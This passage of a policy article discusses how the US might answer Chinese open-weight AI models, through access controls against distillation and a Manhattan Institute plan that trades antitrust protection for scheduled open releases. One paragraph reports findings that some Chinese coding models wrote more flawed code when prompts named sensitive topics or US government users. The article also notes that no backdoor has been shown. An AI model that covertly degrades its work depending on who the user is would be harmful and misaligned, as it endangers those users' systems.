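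Controlling access to American closed models also makes sense if rivals learn from the models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Stricter checks on customers could slow the next Chinese model, although distillation explains only part of China's progress. Under the June directive, Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well as foreigners, which shows how disruptive broad restrictions would be.

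### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to get American companies to publish more open-weight models. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

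The think tank's reasons are partly commercial. Among models with over 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese releases have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. American releases are also irregular, so companies can't plan products around them. A schedule would help, and competition between hosts should keep prices low.

It also worries about the security of Chinese models. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. These results justify testing the code, but they don't show that anyone planned the behaviour. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges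 that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

The proposal has an advantage over DeepSeek's policy because outsiders would evaluate a model before anyone could download it. But it is hard to find a model that is safe to publish, better than its Chinese rivals and not too valuable to its developer. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but admits that the range is narrow.

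The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so an American laboratory that waited six months before publishing a model would often release something weaker than the best Chinese alternative. To do better, it would have to publish within about four months and give up much of the time in which it can sell exclusive access. Publishing the full weights would also give rivals more to learn from than the answers they can now collect through a service.

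An open-weight model good enough to beat the Chinese ones would usually be the strongest in the world. Evaluators would therefore have to approve models more capable than any that attackers can already download.

The schedule could also put pressure on evaluators, because a laboratory that missed a release might lose its antitrust protection. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a laboratory keep the protection when a model fails its evaluation, as long as the laboratory publishes a safer model later.
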